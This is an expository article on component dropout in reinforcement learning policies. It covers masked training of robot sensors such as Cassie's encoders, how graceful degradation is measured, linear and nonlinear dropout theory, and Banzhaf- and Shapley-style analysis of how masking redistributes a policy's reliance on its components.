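# Component dropout and modularity in reinforcement learning policies

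## What it means to drop a component and to degrade gracefully

Component dropout trains a control policy to keep working when parts of it are missing. Random parts are disabled during training, so the policy has to learn to get reward without them. A component is any part that can be disabled as a unit, such as a hidden unit in a neural network, a sensor, a joint, an expert sub-network, or a teammate. A related idea is modularity, which means that a system is divided into groups of parts, with strong ties inside each group and weak ties between groups. One might hope that a modular policy could lose a whole group without much harm to the rest.

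In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, Peri, Pandit and colleagues had Cassie, a two-legged robot, walk a short course with one joint encoder disabled and its reading replaced by zero. Without the left-shin encoder, an ordinary walking policy fell over, while a policy that had lost random sensors throughout training kept walking at close to the commanded speed. Without the left-tarsus encoder (the tarsus is the next segment of the leg), the ordinary policy stayed upright but slowed, taking about 12 seconds instead of 8. Each figure comes from only two trials, so the exact times mean little, but the right leg showed the same pattern. If a policy's reliance on a component is defined as the performance it loses without that component, the ordinary policy relied heavily on the shin encoders and lightly on the tarsus encoders, though nobody had designed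 it that way.

A policy maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. Each step yields a reward $r_t$, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. Many algorithms train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the expected return from a given situation. An action that turns out better than the critic's estimate has a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely.

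Peri and colleagues trained Cassie's policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm from 2017. PPO is on-policy: it gathers experience with the current policy, learns from that batch, then gathers a new one. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) explains, PPO makes several updates on each batch, so the policy drifts away from the version that collected the data. A probability ratio measures the drift:

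$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the updated policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and the denominator is the probability that the version used to collect the data gave it. PPO clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1, so that pushing the policy beyond the band brings no further gain. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) explains that a drastic change of policy could destabilise learning.

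### From hidden units to whole components

Ordinary dropout works on the hidden units of a network. At each training step every unit $i$ draws a mask value $m_i$, which is 1 with probability $q$ (the keep rate) and 0 with probability $p = 1-q$ (the drop rate). The network then replaces the unit's activation $h_i$ with

$$\tilde h_i=\frac{m_i}{q}\,h_i, \qquad m_i\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(q).$$

Dividing by $q$ keeps each unit's average output unchanged, since $q\cdot h_i/q + p\cdot 0 = h_i$, so the full network can run at test time without correction. The original version of dropout, introduced in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012), made the correction after training instead. It omitted each unit with probability 0.5 during training, without rescaling the remaining units, and then halved all the outgoing weights.

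Dropout was designed to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with several specific other units. Networks with many co-adapted units fit their training data closely but do worse on new data. Because any of the other units may be dropped during training, each unit has to learn something useful in many contexts. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the best published result for a plain feedforward network was 160 errors on the test set. Dropout on the hidden units reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

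Those scores come from the complete network, with all units restored. Hinton and colleagues wanted better predictions on new data and did not measure how well the network worked after damage. The closest they came to discussing damage was a closing comparison with a theory of sexual reproduction, which holds that a function that depends on many co-adapted genes is more fragile than one that small groups of genes can achieve in several alternative ways. Component dropout applies this idea directly to the loss of a policy's components.

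Dropping a component rather than a unit requires a single mask value for all of the component's readings, because a sensor may deliver a dozen numbers and lose them all when it breaks. Masking each reading independently almost never simulates such a loss. In *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot's policy on 49 readings from each of the last 15 time steps and deleted a random share of these 735 values. One joint's position and velocity account for 30 of them, and under a 50% mask the chance of deleting all 30 at once is below one in a billion. The training therefore gave the policy a lot of practice at filling gaps from neighbouring readings and earlier time steps, but almost none at working without a joint encoder.

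The division by $q$ does not carry over well either. Doubling a hidden activation to compensate for a dropped neighbour is harmless, but doubling a joint angle gives the policy a false leg position. Peri and colleagues set the missing proprioceptive readings to zero and added a binary flag for each sensor to show whether it was present.

### Four distinctions

Masking happens during training and drops a new random selection of components each time, whereas removal happens at test time, by experiment or by accident, and usually lasts. Older work on faults in neural networks made a similar distinction. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) separates learning fault tolerance, which concerns faults during training, from operational fault tolerance, which concerns faults that occur after a network has learned without any. Component dropout uses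 faults during training to prepare a policy for faults after it, and the two may differ in kind or severity. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) reports tests of a legged robot's student policy (one that learns from a teacher policy) under sensor damage beyond anything in its training range. Missing points in the depth images did no harm, but switching off a whole camera did on some terrains.

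A missing signal also differs from a noisy one. *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) models inaccuracy in the distance sensors in a robot's feet as a fixed offset, a proportional error and Gaussian noise. It handles missing readings separately, by setting a random fraction to zero at each time step. Wrong signals can do more damage than absent ones. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, found that a failed hidden neuron can cause much worse output errors than the loss of its contribution would. Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989), in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, studied a type of network with an adjustable degree of generalisation. They found that more generalisation made the network less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to weights stuck at an extreme value. Training a policy only with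 zeroed inputs therefore gives no particular reason to expect it to cope with a sensor that jams at its maximum.

Cassie's masked policy received a failure flag, an input that marks which components are currently missing. Peri and colleagues likewise list as a key assumption that the agent already knows which sensors have failed. *One Masked Model is All You Need for Sensor Fault Detection* (2024) divides the engineering problem into detecting a fault, isolating the faulty sensor, and accommodation, which means carrying on without that sensor. A flag provides the results of the first two steps in advance. By contrast, *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) corrupts up to five sensors without notifying the agent. Without a flag, a zero could mean that a sensor is missing or that a joint is really at angle zero. The two settings therefore pose different problems, and a score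 from one predicts little about the other.

Losing an input is different from losing the power to act. A robot with a dead encoder is as strong as before, and in principle some policy might still make it walk perfectly if the other sensors carry enough information. A dead motor changes what the body can do, so even the best possible policy may score lower. The encoders that Peri and colleagues disabled were all on joints without motors. Two of Cassie's motors malfunctioned during the experiments for *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Parameterized Locomotion Control of Bipedal Robots* (2021), which cites the episode as evidence of its policy's robustness. The malfunction was an accident rather than a controlled test, but it did reduce the robot's strength, a problem that training with missing sensors does not directly address.

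### Measuring the decline

*Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) defines graceful degradation as a gradual decrease in performance as failures accumulate, without abrupt collapse. Kulakov and colleagues distinguish it from strict fault tolerance, which requires the system to keep working properly, whereas a gracefully degrading policy may perform worse as components fail.

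A natural way to show degradation is a removal curve, which plots performance against the number or share of components removed. Kulakov and colleagues drew one for a simulated network of 2,000 neurons that had memorised 20 patterns, averaging over 1,000 runs. The network gave the correct output 90% of the time with 2% of its neurons faulty, 60% with 5% faulty, and 50% with 10% faulty. They describe this decline as graceful "in some sense", a fair qualification given the drop of 30 percentage points between 2% and 5% damage. They also warn that the effects of single faults do not simply add up. For example, two sensors may be able to substitute for each other, so that removing either one does no harm but removing both is disastrous. Only tests that remove several components together can reveal this, and the number of tests grows quickly. With seven sensors, there are already 21 pairs and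 127 possible combinations of failure.

With so many combinations, the order of removal matters. *AnyMorph* (2022) ranked a robot's sensors by how much attention the policy paid to each, then cumulatively replaced them with random noise, starting with the least attended. If attention reflects reliance even roughly, this order does the least damage early on, and almost any policy's performance will hold steady at first. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead blocked two sensors that the researchers knew were crucial to their own human-readable driving program. With each reading blocked half the time, the program still drove 1,477 metres on one track before crashing, while a neural policy drove 71 metres.

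Averages can hide the component that matters most. The invented figures below give the returns of two policies with four sensors each.

| Sensor removed | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| None (nominal performance) | 95 | 100 |
| Left hip | 82 | 99 |
| Right hip | 76 | 97 |
| Left shin | 79 | 98 |
| Right shin | 75 | 18 |
| Mean over removals | 78 | 78 |
| Worst case | 75 | 18 |

Both policies average 78 after losing a sensor, but Policy B is better in four of the five conditions and falls over in the fifth. Component dropout normally maximises the average return over random masks, so if each mask removes one of the four sensors with equal probability, A and B score the same. The weakness of this training method is that its objective does not specifically reward a good worst case. Similarly, the legged robot with the disabled camera did well on most terrains but could not reliably climb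 high obstacles without the right viewpoint.

To compare tasks with different reward scales, researchers often report the share of performance a policy keeps. Liu and colleagues trained a masked student policy to imitate a PPO-trained teacher and scored it as a fraction of the teacher's reward. On upward stairs, the student earned 95% with all readings present, 91% with a quarter missing, and 87% with half missing. On a smooth slope, it went from 101% to 99%. These results show how well a masked network can perform with gaps in its input, but because the student learned by imitation, they do not show that reinforcement learning would have found the same policy under the same masks.

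A policy can keep a large share of its performance after a failure and still perform poorly. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) compares learned policies with simple oscillators that move the joints in a fixed rhythm. The oscillators use no sensors, so they keep 100% of their performance after any sensor failure. But SAC, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, beat them on most tasks when no sensors failed. Any claim of robustness should therefore be accompanied by how much performance the training gives up when nothing is broken. This loss looks small in Liu and colleagues' work. On the upward stairs, the masked policy reached 95% of the teacher's reward, while unmasked transformer policies reached 99 to 100%, though part of that gap may come from differences in network design.

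### Earlier work on networks that lose units

Engineers were disabling neurons long before dropout was named. They hoped to put neural networks on large silicon chips, where some manufacturing faults are unavoidable, and were encouraged by the comparison with brains. May and Hammerstrom (1988), in *Fault Simulation of a Wafer-Scale Integrated Neural Network*, assumed that neural networks degrade gracefully, but *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning* (1990) reported that fault tolerance is not self-evident and depends on a suitable learning scheme. Kulakov and colleagues describe two attempts to build in fault tolerance. One procedure copies hidden units, and the other deletes the least relevant neurons and duplicates the most relevant.

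Other researchers trained networks to tolerate faults. In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, Judd and Munro made hidden units misfire at random during training by flipping the sign of their output. In their task, one of eight inputs is active, and the network has to activate the matching output through 30 unreliable hidden units. They trained four networks, with misfire rates of 0, 5, 10 and 30%, and tested each across a wide range of fault rates. Networks with more misfires in training did better under faults because their hidden-layer patterns for different inputs had moved further apart, so a few flipped units no longer turned one pattern into another.

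Judd and Munro's most informative experiment for component dropout used structured faults. Six hidden units formed two groups of three, and in each trial one unit in each group could misfire. The network learned to store every signal in triplicate within each group, so that two good copies could outvote a bad one. The structure of the faults in training thus shaped the redundancy it learned. The network succeeded only after Judd and Munro added a small, reliable layer to decode the copies, because it needed enough processing after the hidden units to use the redundancy.

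Segee and Carter (1994), in *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks*, found that training with random, intermittent faults greatly improved the fault tolerance of radial basis function networks, in which each unit responds to its own small region of the input. It only marginally improved that of multilayer perceptrons, the layered networks that many control policies still use. This result is in tension with the 2025 NeuroComp paper, which states as a theorem that a network trained with dropout degrades gracefully. The experiments in that paper use a synthetic regression task and two hidden layers of ten neurons.

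The case for component dropout in reinforcement learning rests on the claims that masking spreads a policy's reliance over many components and that spreading reliance makes performance fall gradually as components are removed. Either claim can fail while the other holds. In the open-loop study, a policy trained with one randomised sensor learned to ignore it. The policy lost nothing because that sensor carried no useful information, but ignoring an informative sensor would make the policy rely more on the others. Even when reliance is spread evenly, performance may not fall gradually. If performance is the sum of ten equal contributions, each removal reduces it by a tenth of the original total. If it is the product of ten equal factors, and a missing component counts as zero, reliance is just as even but the first removal reduces performance to zero.

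## How random masking changes what a policy relies on

Random masking spreads a policy's reliance only if spreading it raises the quantity that training maximises. When the mask stays fixed through an episode, that quantity has a simple form. Suppose a policy has $n$ components, and before each episode training keeps each one with probability $q$ and switches it off otherwise. Call the set of kept components $S$, and let $J(S)$ be the expected return when only the components in $S$ are present. Masked training then maximises

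$$F(q)=\sum_{S} q^{|S|}(1-q)^{n-|S|}\,J(S).$$

With four components and a keep rate of $q=0.8$, the policy has all four in 41% of episodes. It lacks one in another 41%, two in 15%, and three or four in under 3%, so most of its training happens with at most one component missing. With ten components at the same keep rate, only 11% of episodes have none missing.

The value of $J(S)$ depends on what the policy receives in place of a missing reading. Peri and colleagues sent zeros. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes two other conventions from work on explaining predictions. One averages over the missing inputs' possible values given the known inputs, and the other averages over their overall distribution. The first partly restores a missing reading from the readings correlated with it, so a redundant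 sensor will usually look less important than it does under zeroing. Beechey and colleagues also define a counterpart of $J(S)$ for reinforcement learning, the expected return when the policy knows only some features. In their definition the features are unknown at a single state, which is a milder test than leaving a sensor broken until the episode ends.

### What one component adds

Now give each component its own keep rate $q_i$. Component $i$ is present with probability $q_i$ and absent otherwise, so $F$ equals $q_i$ times the average return with it plus $(1-q_i)$ times the average return without it. The slope of $F$ in $q_i$ is the difference between those two averages:

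$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial q_i}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} P(T)\,\bigl[J(T\cup\{i\})-J(T)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all components, and $P(T)$ is the probability that $T$ is exactly the set of components other than $i$ that survive masking. The bracket is the marginal contribution of component $i$, meaning the return it adds when the components in $T$ are present. The slope is the average of this contribution over all possible sets $T$, weighted by $P(T)$.

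The same formula appears in cooperative game theory, with players in place of components and a coalition's worth in place of the return. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) shows that the slope is a weighted Banzhaf value, which becomes the ordinary Banzhaf value when every keep rate is 1/2. Game theorists use the Banzhaf value to measure a player's actual power. *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks* (2023) describes it as the expected gain from adding a player when a separate fair coin toss decides whether each other player joins.

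Beechey and colleagues illustrate power with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. Any two parties can pass a vote, but no party can do so alone. Party C therefore decides the outcome whenever exactly one of the big parties is in favour, which happens in two of the four ways A and B can vote. Its Banzhaf value is 1/2, the same as for a party with 49 seats.

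Three sensors can take the place of the parties, with a policy that earns a return of 1 if at least two of them work and 0 otherwise. Removing one sensor from the intact robot does not change the return, so the policy's reliance on each sensor, as defined earlier, is zero, but each sensor has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. At keep rate $q$, the slope is $2q(1-q)$, which is 0.5 at $q=0.5$, 0.32 at $q=0.8$, and 0.18 at $q=0.9$, and approaches zero as $q$ approaches 1. The Banzhaf value measures how much a sensor adds to a robot that has typically lost half of its other sensors. Anyone who measures importance under 50% masks and treats the result as the loss from a single failure will overstate that loss, badly in a case like this one.

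A better-known alternative is the Shapley value, which averages a component's marginal contribution over every order in which the components could join. This is equivalent to drawing $q$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and averaging the slopes. Each of the three sensors has a Shapley value of 1/3. Shapley values always add up to the total gain, which is the return with all components minus the return with none. Banzhaf values don't have to, and in this example they add up to 1.5 when the total gain is 1.

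These identities follow from the definition of $J(S)$ alone, so they hold for any policy, regardless of how it was trained. But they describe a finished policy, and training changes the policy's weights and, with them, every $J(S)$. A case small enough to solve helps show the direction of these changes.

### Four copies of one signal

Let four components each carry the same signal $s$, scaled so that $\mathbb{E}[s^2]=1$, and let the desired output be $s$ itself. The policy multiplies component $i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. During training each component survives with probability $q$, and the survivors are divided by $q$ as in ordinary dropout, so the output is $\sum_i (m_i/q)\,w_i s$. Its average over masks is $s\sum_i w_i$. Each factor $m_i/q$ has variance $(1-q)/q$, and the masks are independent, so the expected squared error is

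$$\Bigl(1-\sum_i w_i\Bigr)^2+\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_i w_i^2.$$

The term on the left is the error of the intact policy. Masking adds the term on the right, which depends on how the weights divide the work. Without masking, any four weights that sum to 1 are perfect, and training has no reason to choose between them. At $q=0.8$ the choice matters a great deal:

| Squared error | Weights (1, 0, 0, 0) | Weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
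|---|---|---|
| Average over training masks | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| All components present | 0 | 0 |
| Worst single component removed | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Worst two removed | 1 | 0.25 |
| Worst three removed | 1 | 0.5625 |

Spreading the weights cuts the training error to a quarter of its previous value and replaces total failure with a gradual decline, so both parts of the case for component dropout hold in this example.

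The weights in the right-hand column are slightly larger than the best ones. The exact optimum gives each component about 0.235, for a total of 0.94, because a smaller output also varies less from mask to mask. The intact policy then has a squared error of about 0.0035, a small loss in nominal performance. A policy with a failure flag could avoid even that loss, because when the flag showed that one component was gone, the policy could weight the other three by 1/3 each and make no error.

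The preference for equal weights comes from squaring the error, which makes one large loss worse than several small ones. Return does not have to behave that way. If it were proportional to the surviving weight, masked training would favor neither column. Now suppose the robot either stays up or falls, the weights still sum to 1, and staying up takes at least 90% of the total weight. A policy that puts all the weight on one component stays up whenever that component survives, in 80% of episodes. A policy with equal weights stays up only when all four survive, in 41% of episodes, so masked training would concentrate the reliance. If half the weight is enough, equal weights succeed in 97% of episodes, and masking would spread the reliance again. Whether masking concentrates or spreads reliance can therefore depend on how much of the weight the task requires.

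### Why linear networks share the work equally

The four-copies example is a small case of a general theorem. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Let $v_i$ be the vector of weights coming into hidden unit $i$ and $u_i$ the vector of weights going out. Training with dropout then minimises

$$\text{loss}+\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_i \|u_i\|^2\,\|v_i\|^2.$$

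The product $\|u_i\|\,\|v_i\|$ measures how strongly unit $i$ can carry a signal from input to output. Mianjy and colleagues prove that this product is the same for every hidden unit at any global optimum. They describe the result as a bias towards many units of limited influence rather than a few important ones.

The proof works because many different sets of weights in a linear network produce the same map from input to output, and the loss depends only on that map. Rotating the hidden layer, for example, replaces each hidden unit with a mixture of several and undoes the mixture in the outgoing weights. This leaves the output unchanged but changes the penalty. For a given sum of the products, the sum of their squares is smallest when all the products are equal. Mianjy and colleagues show that every such map can be produced by an equalised network, which has the lowest possible penalty for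 that map. So at any drop rate above zero, a network with unequal units has an equalised counterpart that computes the same map with a lower penalty.

In the paper's simulations, networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units evened out quickly, and did so faster at higher drop rates. The theorem assumes squared error, a target that is exactly a linear function of the input, and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. It also concerns the expected loss, as if data were unlimited.

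Equal sharing comes with a loss of detail. Mianjy and colleagues show that the optimal network also shrinks the map and may delete its weaker parts. For example, a task might have two independent signals whose correct responses have strengths 1 and 0.1. With four hidden units and half of them dropped at a time, the best network under their formula passes on the strong signal at strength 0.8 and ignores the weak one. A policy trained like this might lose fine corrections while keeping its main responses, and a removal test that scores only large failures would not detect that loss.

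Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, extended the analysis to linear networks with many layers. They show that the dropout penalty is the variance of the output across random sub-networks, so training favours networks whose sub-networks give similar outputs. For a single output, they prove that the optimum is equalised and shrunk by a factor $1/(1+\nu)$, where $\nu$ depends on the drop rate and the network's shape. In the four-copies example, $\nu$ is 0.0625, which gives the total weight of 0.94 found above. With several outputs, their description of the optimum also requires a large enough gap between the strongest and second-strongest parts of the map.

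### When one component is better than the others

The rotation in the proof works because training can make any hidden unit carry any mixture of the incoming signals. Training cannot do this with sensors, because changing the weights cannot make a joint encoder measure what a camera sees. Equalisation for hidden units therefore does not imply equalisation for sensors, joints or teammates, and a case with two unequal components shows how far from equal the result can be.

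Let component 1 deliver the exact signal $s$, and let component 2 deliver $s$ plus independent noise of variance 1. The expected squared error under masking is now

$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2+\frac{1-q}{q}\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)+\frac{1}{q}\,w_2^2.$$

The last term is the noise that gets through when component 2 is present, and dividing by $q$ enlarges it. Setting both derivatives to zero gives the best weights at each keep rate.

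| | No masking | $q=0.8$ | $q=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the exact component | 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the noisy component | 0 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Squared error, both present | 0 | 0.045 | 0.20 |
| Squared error, noisy component removed | 0 | 0.087 | 0.33 |
| Squared error, exact component removed | 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

At $q=0.8$ the exact component still has six times the weight of the noisy one, and losing it still greatly increases the error. Masking more heavily, at $q=0.5$, more than quadruples the error of the intact policy but lowers the error after losing the exact component only from 0.79 to 0.76. Much of the apparent levelling of the weights comes from shrinking the strong one, and very little from increasing the weak one.

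In general the ratio of the two weights is $(2-q)/(1-q)$. It falls from 6 at $q=0.8$ to 3 at $q=0.5$, and it never goes below 2 however often training drops the components. If the policy could detect that only the noisy component was present, it could give that component a weight of 0.5 and reduce the error to 0.5. But it has to use the same weights for every mask, and at $q=0.8$ the exact component is present in most episodes. Training could also drop the exact component more often than the noisy one, but that would change the objective.

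In a robot, uniform masking should spread the policy's reliance well across sensors that carry similar information, such as neighbouring joint encoders. It should help much less with a sensor that has no good substitute. The policy learns to rely on that sensor a little less, but it learns little about how to act when the sensor is missing.

### Networks with nonlinear units

Control policies are nonlinear, and dropout theory is less developed for nonlinear networks than for linear ones. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, analysed two-layer networks with a smooth nonlinearity. In their teacher-student set-up, a student network learns from examples labelled by a fixed teacher network, with random error added to the labels. When the number of inputs is very large, a set of differential equations describes the whole of training.

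In one of Mori and Mignacco's examples, the teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. Without dropout, the student's two units see the same examples and fit the same random errors, so their mistakes add up. With dropout that keeps each unit with probability 0.68, the units often train separately, so their mistakes become less correlated and partly cancel. Each unit ends up less aligned with the teacher than it would without dropout, but the pair predicts better. The best probability of keeping a unit is close to 1 without label noise and falls as the noise grows. Both this benefit and the one Hinton and colleagues found on handwritten digits are improvements in the complete network's predictions. Mori and Mignacco did not remove units after training.

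Their result on specialisation is more relevant to reliance. When a student with as many hidden units as the teacher trains without dropout, it passes through a plateau on which every student unit resembles every teacher unit equally. Later the symmetry breaks, and each student unit comes to match one teacher unit. Mori and Mignacco find that, for small learning rates, this happens only if the keep rate is above a critical value. Below it, the plateau is stable and the units never specialise. Such units can substitute for one another, but the network never learns to represent the separate features of the task. Strong masking can therefore create redundancy by preventing specialisation that the task needs.

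Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, challenge the idea that dropout makes units independent. They studied networks of rectified linear units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The networks had to output 1 when all the inputs were 1, and 0 when all the inputs were 0. They prove that when half of the inputs and hidden units are dropped and the hidden layers are wide enough, every optimal network with two inputs, or with more than 18, has at least one negative weight, even though one would expect such a simple task to need only positive weights.

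In the network constructed for the proof, hidden unit $i$ has a weight of $+1$ on input $i$ and $-1$ on each earlier input. Because of the negative weights, the unit responds only if input $i$ is present and all the earlier ones are missing. A block of such units works like a priority list, using input 1, or input 2 if input 1 is missing, and so on. The block's total output is the same whether one input survives or all of them do.

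This method handles missing inputs very well, and it does so through close coordination between weights, which Helmbold and Long say is arguably a form of co-adaptation. So a policy can be robust to missing sensors while its hidden units depend on one another. The method also requires that a working input never read zero when there is a signal to report, as is the case in the example. A joint that is actually at angle zero would look like a missing sensor, and control would pass down the list. The proof guarantees only that optimal networks use some negative weights, so ordinary training may well find a messier solution.

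Helmbold and Long also describe a small network that has a lower average error with masking than without it. For one input, the correct output is 8, but the intact network outputs 0, for a squared error of 64. With half of its nodes dropped at random, it occasionally outputs 4 or 8, and the average squared error is 54. This cannot happen in the linear networks above, because masking adds a variance to their loss, and a variance is never negative. A good average score under masks therefore does not prove that a nonlinear policy performs well without them.

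The linear and nonlinear results on how masking distributes weight all come from supervised learning, where the input distribution is fixed. A policy's outputs, however, change its later inputs. A robot without its shin encoder stumbles into positions that an intact robot never reaches, and the policy has to act well there too. The objective $F$ accounts for this because $J(S)$ is computed over the whole episode, but the proofs of equal sharing do not.

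### Effects that need several components at once

When a behaviour depends on several components together, a masked policy can practise it only in episodes where all of them are present. If training drops each component independently with probability $p$, $k$ particular components are all present with probability $(1-p)^k$. At $p=0.5$, that is 50% for one component, 25% for two, 12.5% for three and 6.25% for four.

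Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) base their account of dropout on this observation in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*. They split the function a network learns into effects of single inputs, effects of pairs that no single input can explain, effects of triples, and so on. Masking the inputs multiplies a $k$-way effect by $(1-p)^k$ on average. This factor is exact when the effect is a product that becomes zero when any of its inputs is masked. Other effects leave a remainder when an input is missing. The gradient from a $k$-way effect shrinks by the same factor, so the network also learns such effects more slowly.

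This analysis leaves out the usual division by $q$. Dividing by $q$ restores the average of a product but increases its variance, because the effect is either absent or enlarged. For a product of $k$ inputs, masking adds variance equal to $q^{-k}-1$ times the squared size of the effect. At $q=0.8$, that multiplier is 0.25 for one input and 1.44 for four. Under squared error, this added variance still discourages high-order effects.

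Whether suppressing interaction effects helps depends on whether they are real. Lengerich and colleagues trained networks on pure noise, where every effect is spurious, and dropout suppressed the high-order ones most. They also took a document-classification task and added $k$ random features, with a new class that was correct only if all $k$ features exceeded 0.5. The best drop rate fell from 0.375 with one added feature to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. On a large set of bicycle-hire records, where the hour, day and week do interact, the best drop rate was zero. The document and bicycle tests use supervised learning and score the complete network, so they measure how masking affects nominal performance.

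Policies often depend on coordination between components, so training with random masks can greatly reduce their performance. As a hypothetical example, suppose a robot can learn either a coordinated gait that needs four components and returns 100 if all are present and 0 otherwise, or a clumsy gait that needs only one component and returns 60. At a keep rate of $q=0.8$, the coordinated gait averages 41 under masks and the clumsy one 48. Masked training therefore favors the clumsy gait, and nominal performance falls from 100 to 60. Above a keep rate of about 0.84, the coordinated gait has the higher average. Redrawing the mask at every step would put the coordinated gait at a greater disadvantage, because all four components would have to survive every draw.

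A policy that can tell which components are missing can use the coordinated gait when everything works and otherwise switch to the clumsy one, as long as the component that the clumsy gait needs is present. It averages 64 under the same masks, better than either gait alone, and its nominal performance stays at 100. The loss of coordination therefore comes partly from using one behaviour for every mask. Failure flags help the policy choose a gait, as well as showing whether a zero reading is real.

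### Interactions as a game

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, measure the same dependence with the tools of cooperative games. For two components $i$ and $j$ and a set $T$ of others, they compute

$$J(T\cup\{i,j\})-J(T\cup\{i\})-J(T\cup\{j\})+J(T),$$

and average it over sets $T$ with the weights of the Shapley value. They write it for a network's output or loss, and return can take the same place. The result is positive if the two components add more together than separately. It is negative if either can do part of the other's work.

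Zhang and colleagues' argument that dropout weakens interactions again depends on how many patterns of units survive. An interaction between two units often belongs to a larger pattern, such as all the parts of an eye in a picture of a face. Dropout removes some of these units, so fewer patterns remain complete, and large patterns are the least likely to survive. To conclude that the total interaction shrinks, Zhang and colleagues assume that most of the patterns' contributions have the same sign. Otherwise, losing some of them could make the total larger.

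They tested the idea on image classifiers. Networks trained with a drop rate of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, had weaker interactions than networks trained without dropout. In another test, they gave 5% of the training images random labels, which a network can only memorise, and found stronger interactions on those images than on ordinary ones. They then penalised interactions directly. For one classifier trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 66.2% without a penalty to 70.0% with a strong one, compared with 67.5% with dropout. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when they doubled the penalty again, evidently because some interactions were useful.

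For a policy that may lose parts, the sign of an interaction matters as much as its size. Zhang and colleagues measure strength by the absolute value, which treats dependence and redundancy alike. In the four-copies example, take performance to be minus the squared error. With all the weight on one component, every pairwise interaction is exactly zero, even though losing that component removes the whole output. With four equal weights, every pairwise interaction is $-0.125$, because each component can partly replace the others. Masking improved the policy in this example by making the interactions stronger.

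The sign of the interaction between two sensors can also depend on how often sensors are masked, as it does for the three sensors of which any two suffice. Marichal and Mathonet calculate the interaction between two players in the equivalent voting game, weighting coalitions by how likely they are to form. The result is $1-2q$, where $q$ is the probability that the third player takes part, which corresponds to the keep rate. At a keep rate of 0.8, the interaction is $-0.6$ and the two sensors are substitutes, because the third is usually present and only one more is needed. At 0.2, it is $+0.6$, because the third is usually missing and each of the two is then useless without the other.

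## How many lost components a masked network can survive

The drop rate sets how much damage a policy is trained to handle, but later damage may be worse. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether robustness extends past the trained rate. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 2,048 units on the MNIST digits, at drop rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels, while others learned randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Morcos and colleagues then switched off units one by one in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images.

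All the networks lost little accuracy until the share of missing units reached the drop rate used in their training. Past that point, the networks trained on random labels soon began to fail, while those trained on true labels lost much less accuracy. All three drop rates gave similar robustness for true labels.

Morcos and colleagues attribute the early failures to how networks copy memorised facts. A network with spare capacity can protect a fact by storing it in several units, but training encourages only as many copies as the network needs to survive the trained drop rate. This protection can run out quickly. As a rough calculation, suppose a correct answer needs 20 facts, each stored in $c$ units and lost only when all $c$ are missing. If a share $f$ of the network's units is missing, the answer survives with probability of about $(1-f^c)^{20}$. To be right 98% of the time at the drop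 rate used in training, a network needs three copies of each fact if that rate is 0.1 and six if it is 0.3.

| Share of units removed | Correct with 3 copies (trained at 0.1) | Correct with 6 copies (trained at 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 100% |
| 30% | 58% | 99% |
| 50% | 7% | 73% |

The networks trained on true labels did not follow this pattern. Morcos and colleagues argue that a network uses less of its capacity to learn a real regularity than to memorise thousands of unrelated labels, so removing a component at random is less likely to remove one the network depends on.

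The drop rate used in training limits the damage a network can survive more strictly for large layers than for small sets of components. At a drop rate of 0.2, a mask on 2,048 units almost never removes more than 23% of them. A robot with seven sensors and the same drop rate loses three or more of them in 15% of episodes, so its policy gets some practice with at least 43% of its sensors missing. A policy with few components may therefore cope with more damage than its drop rate suggests.

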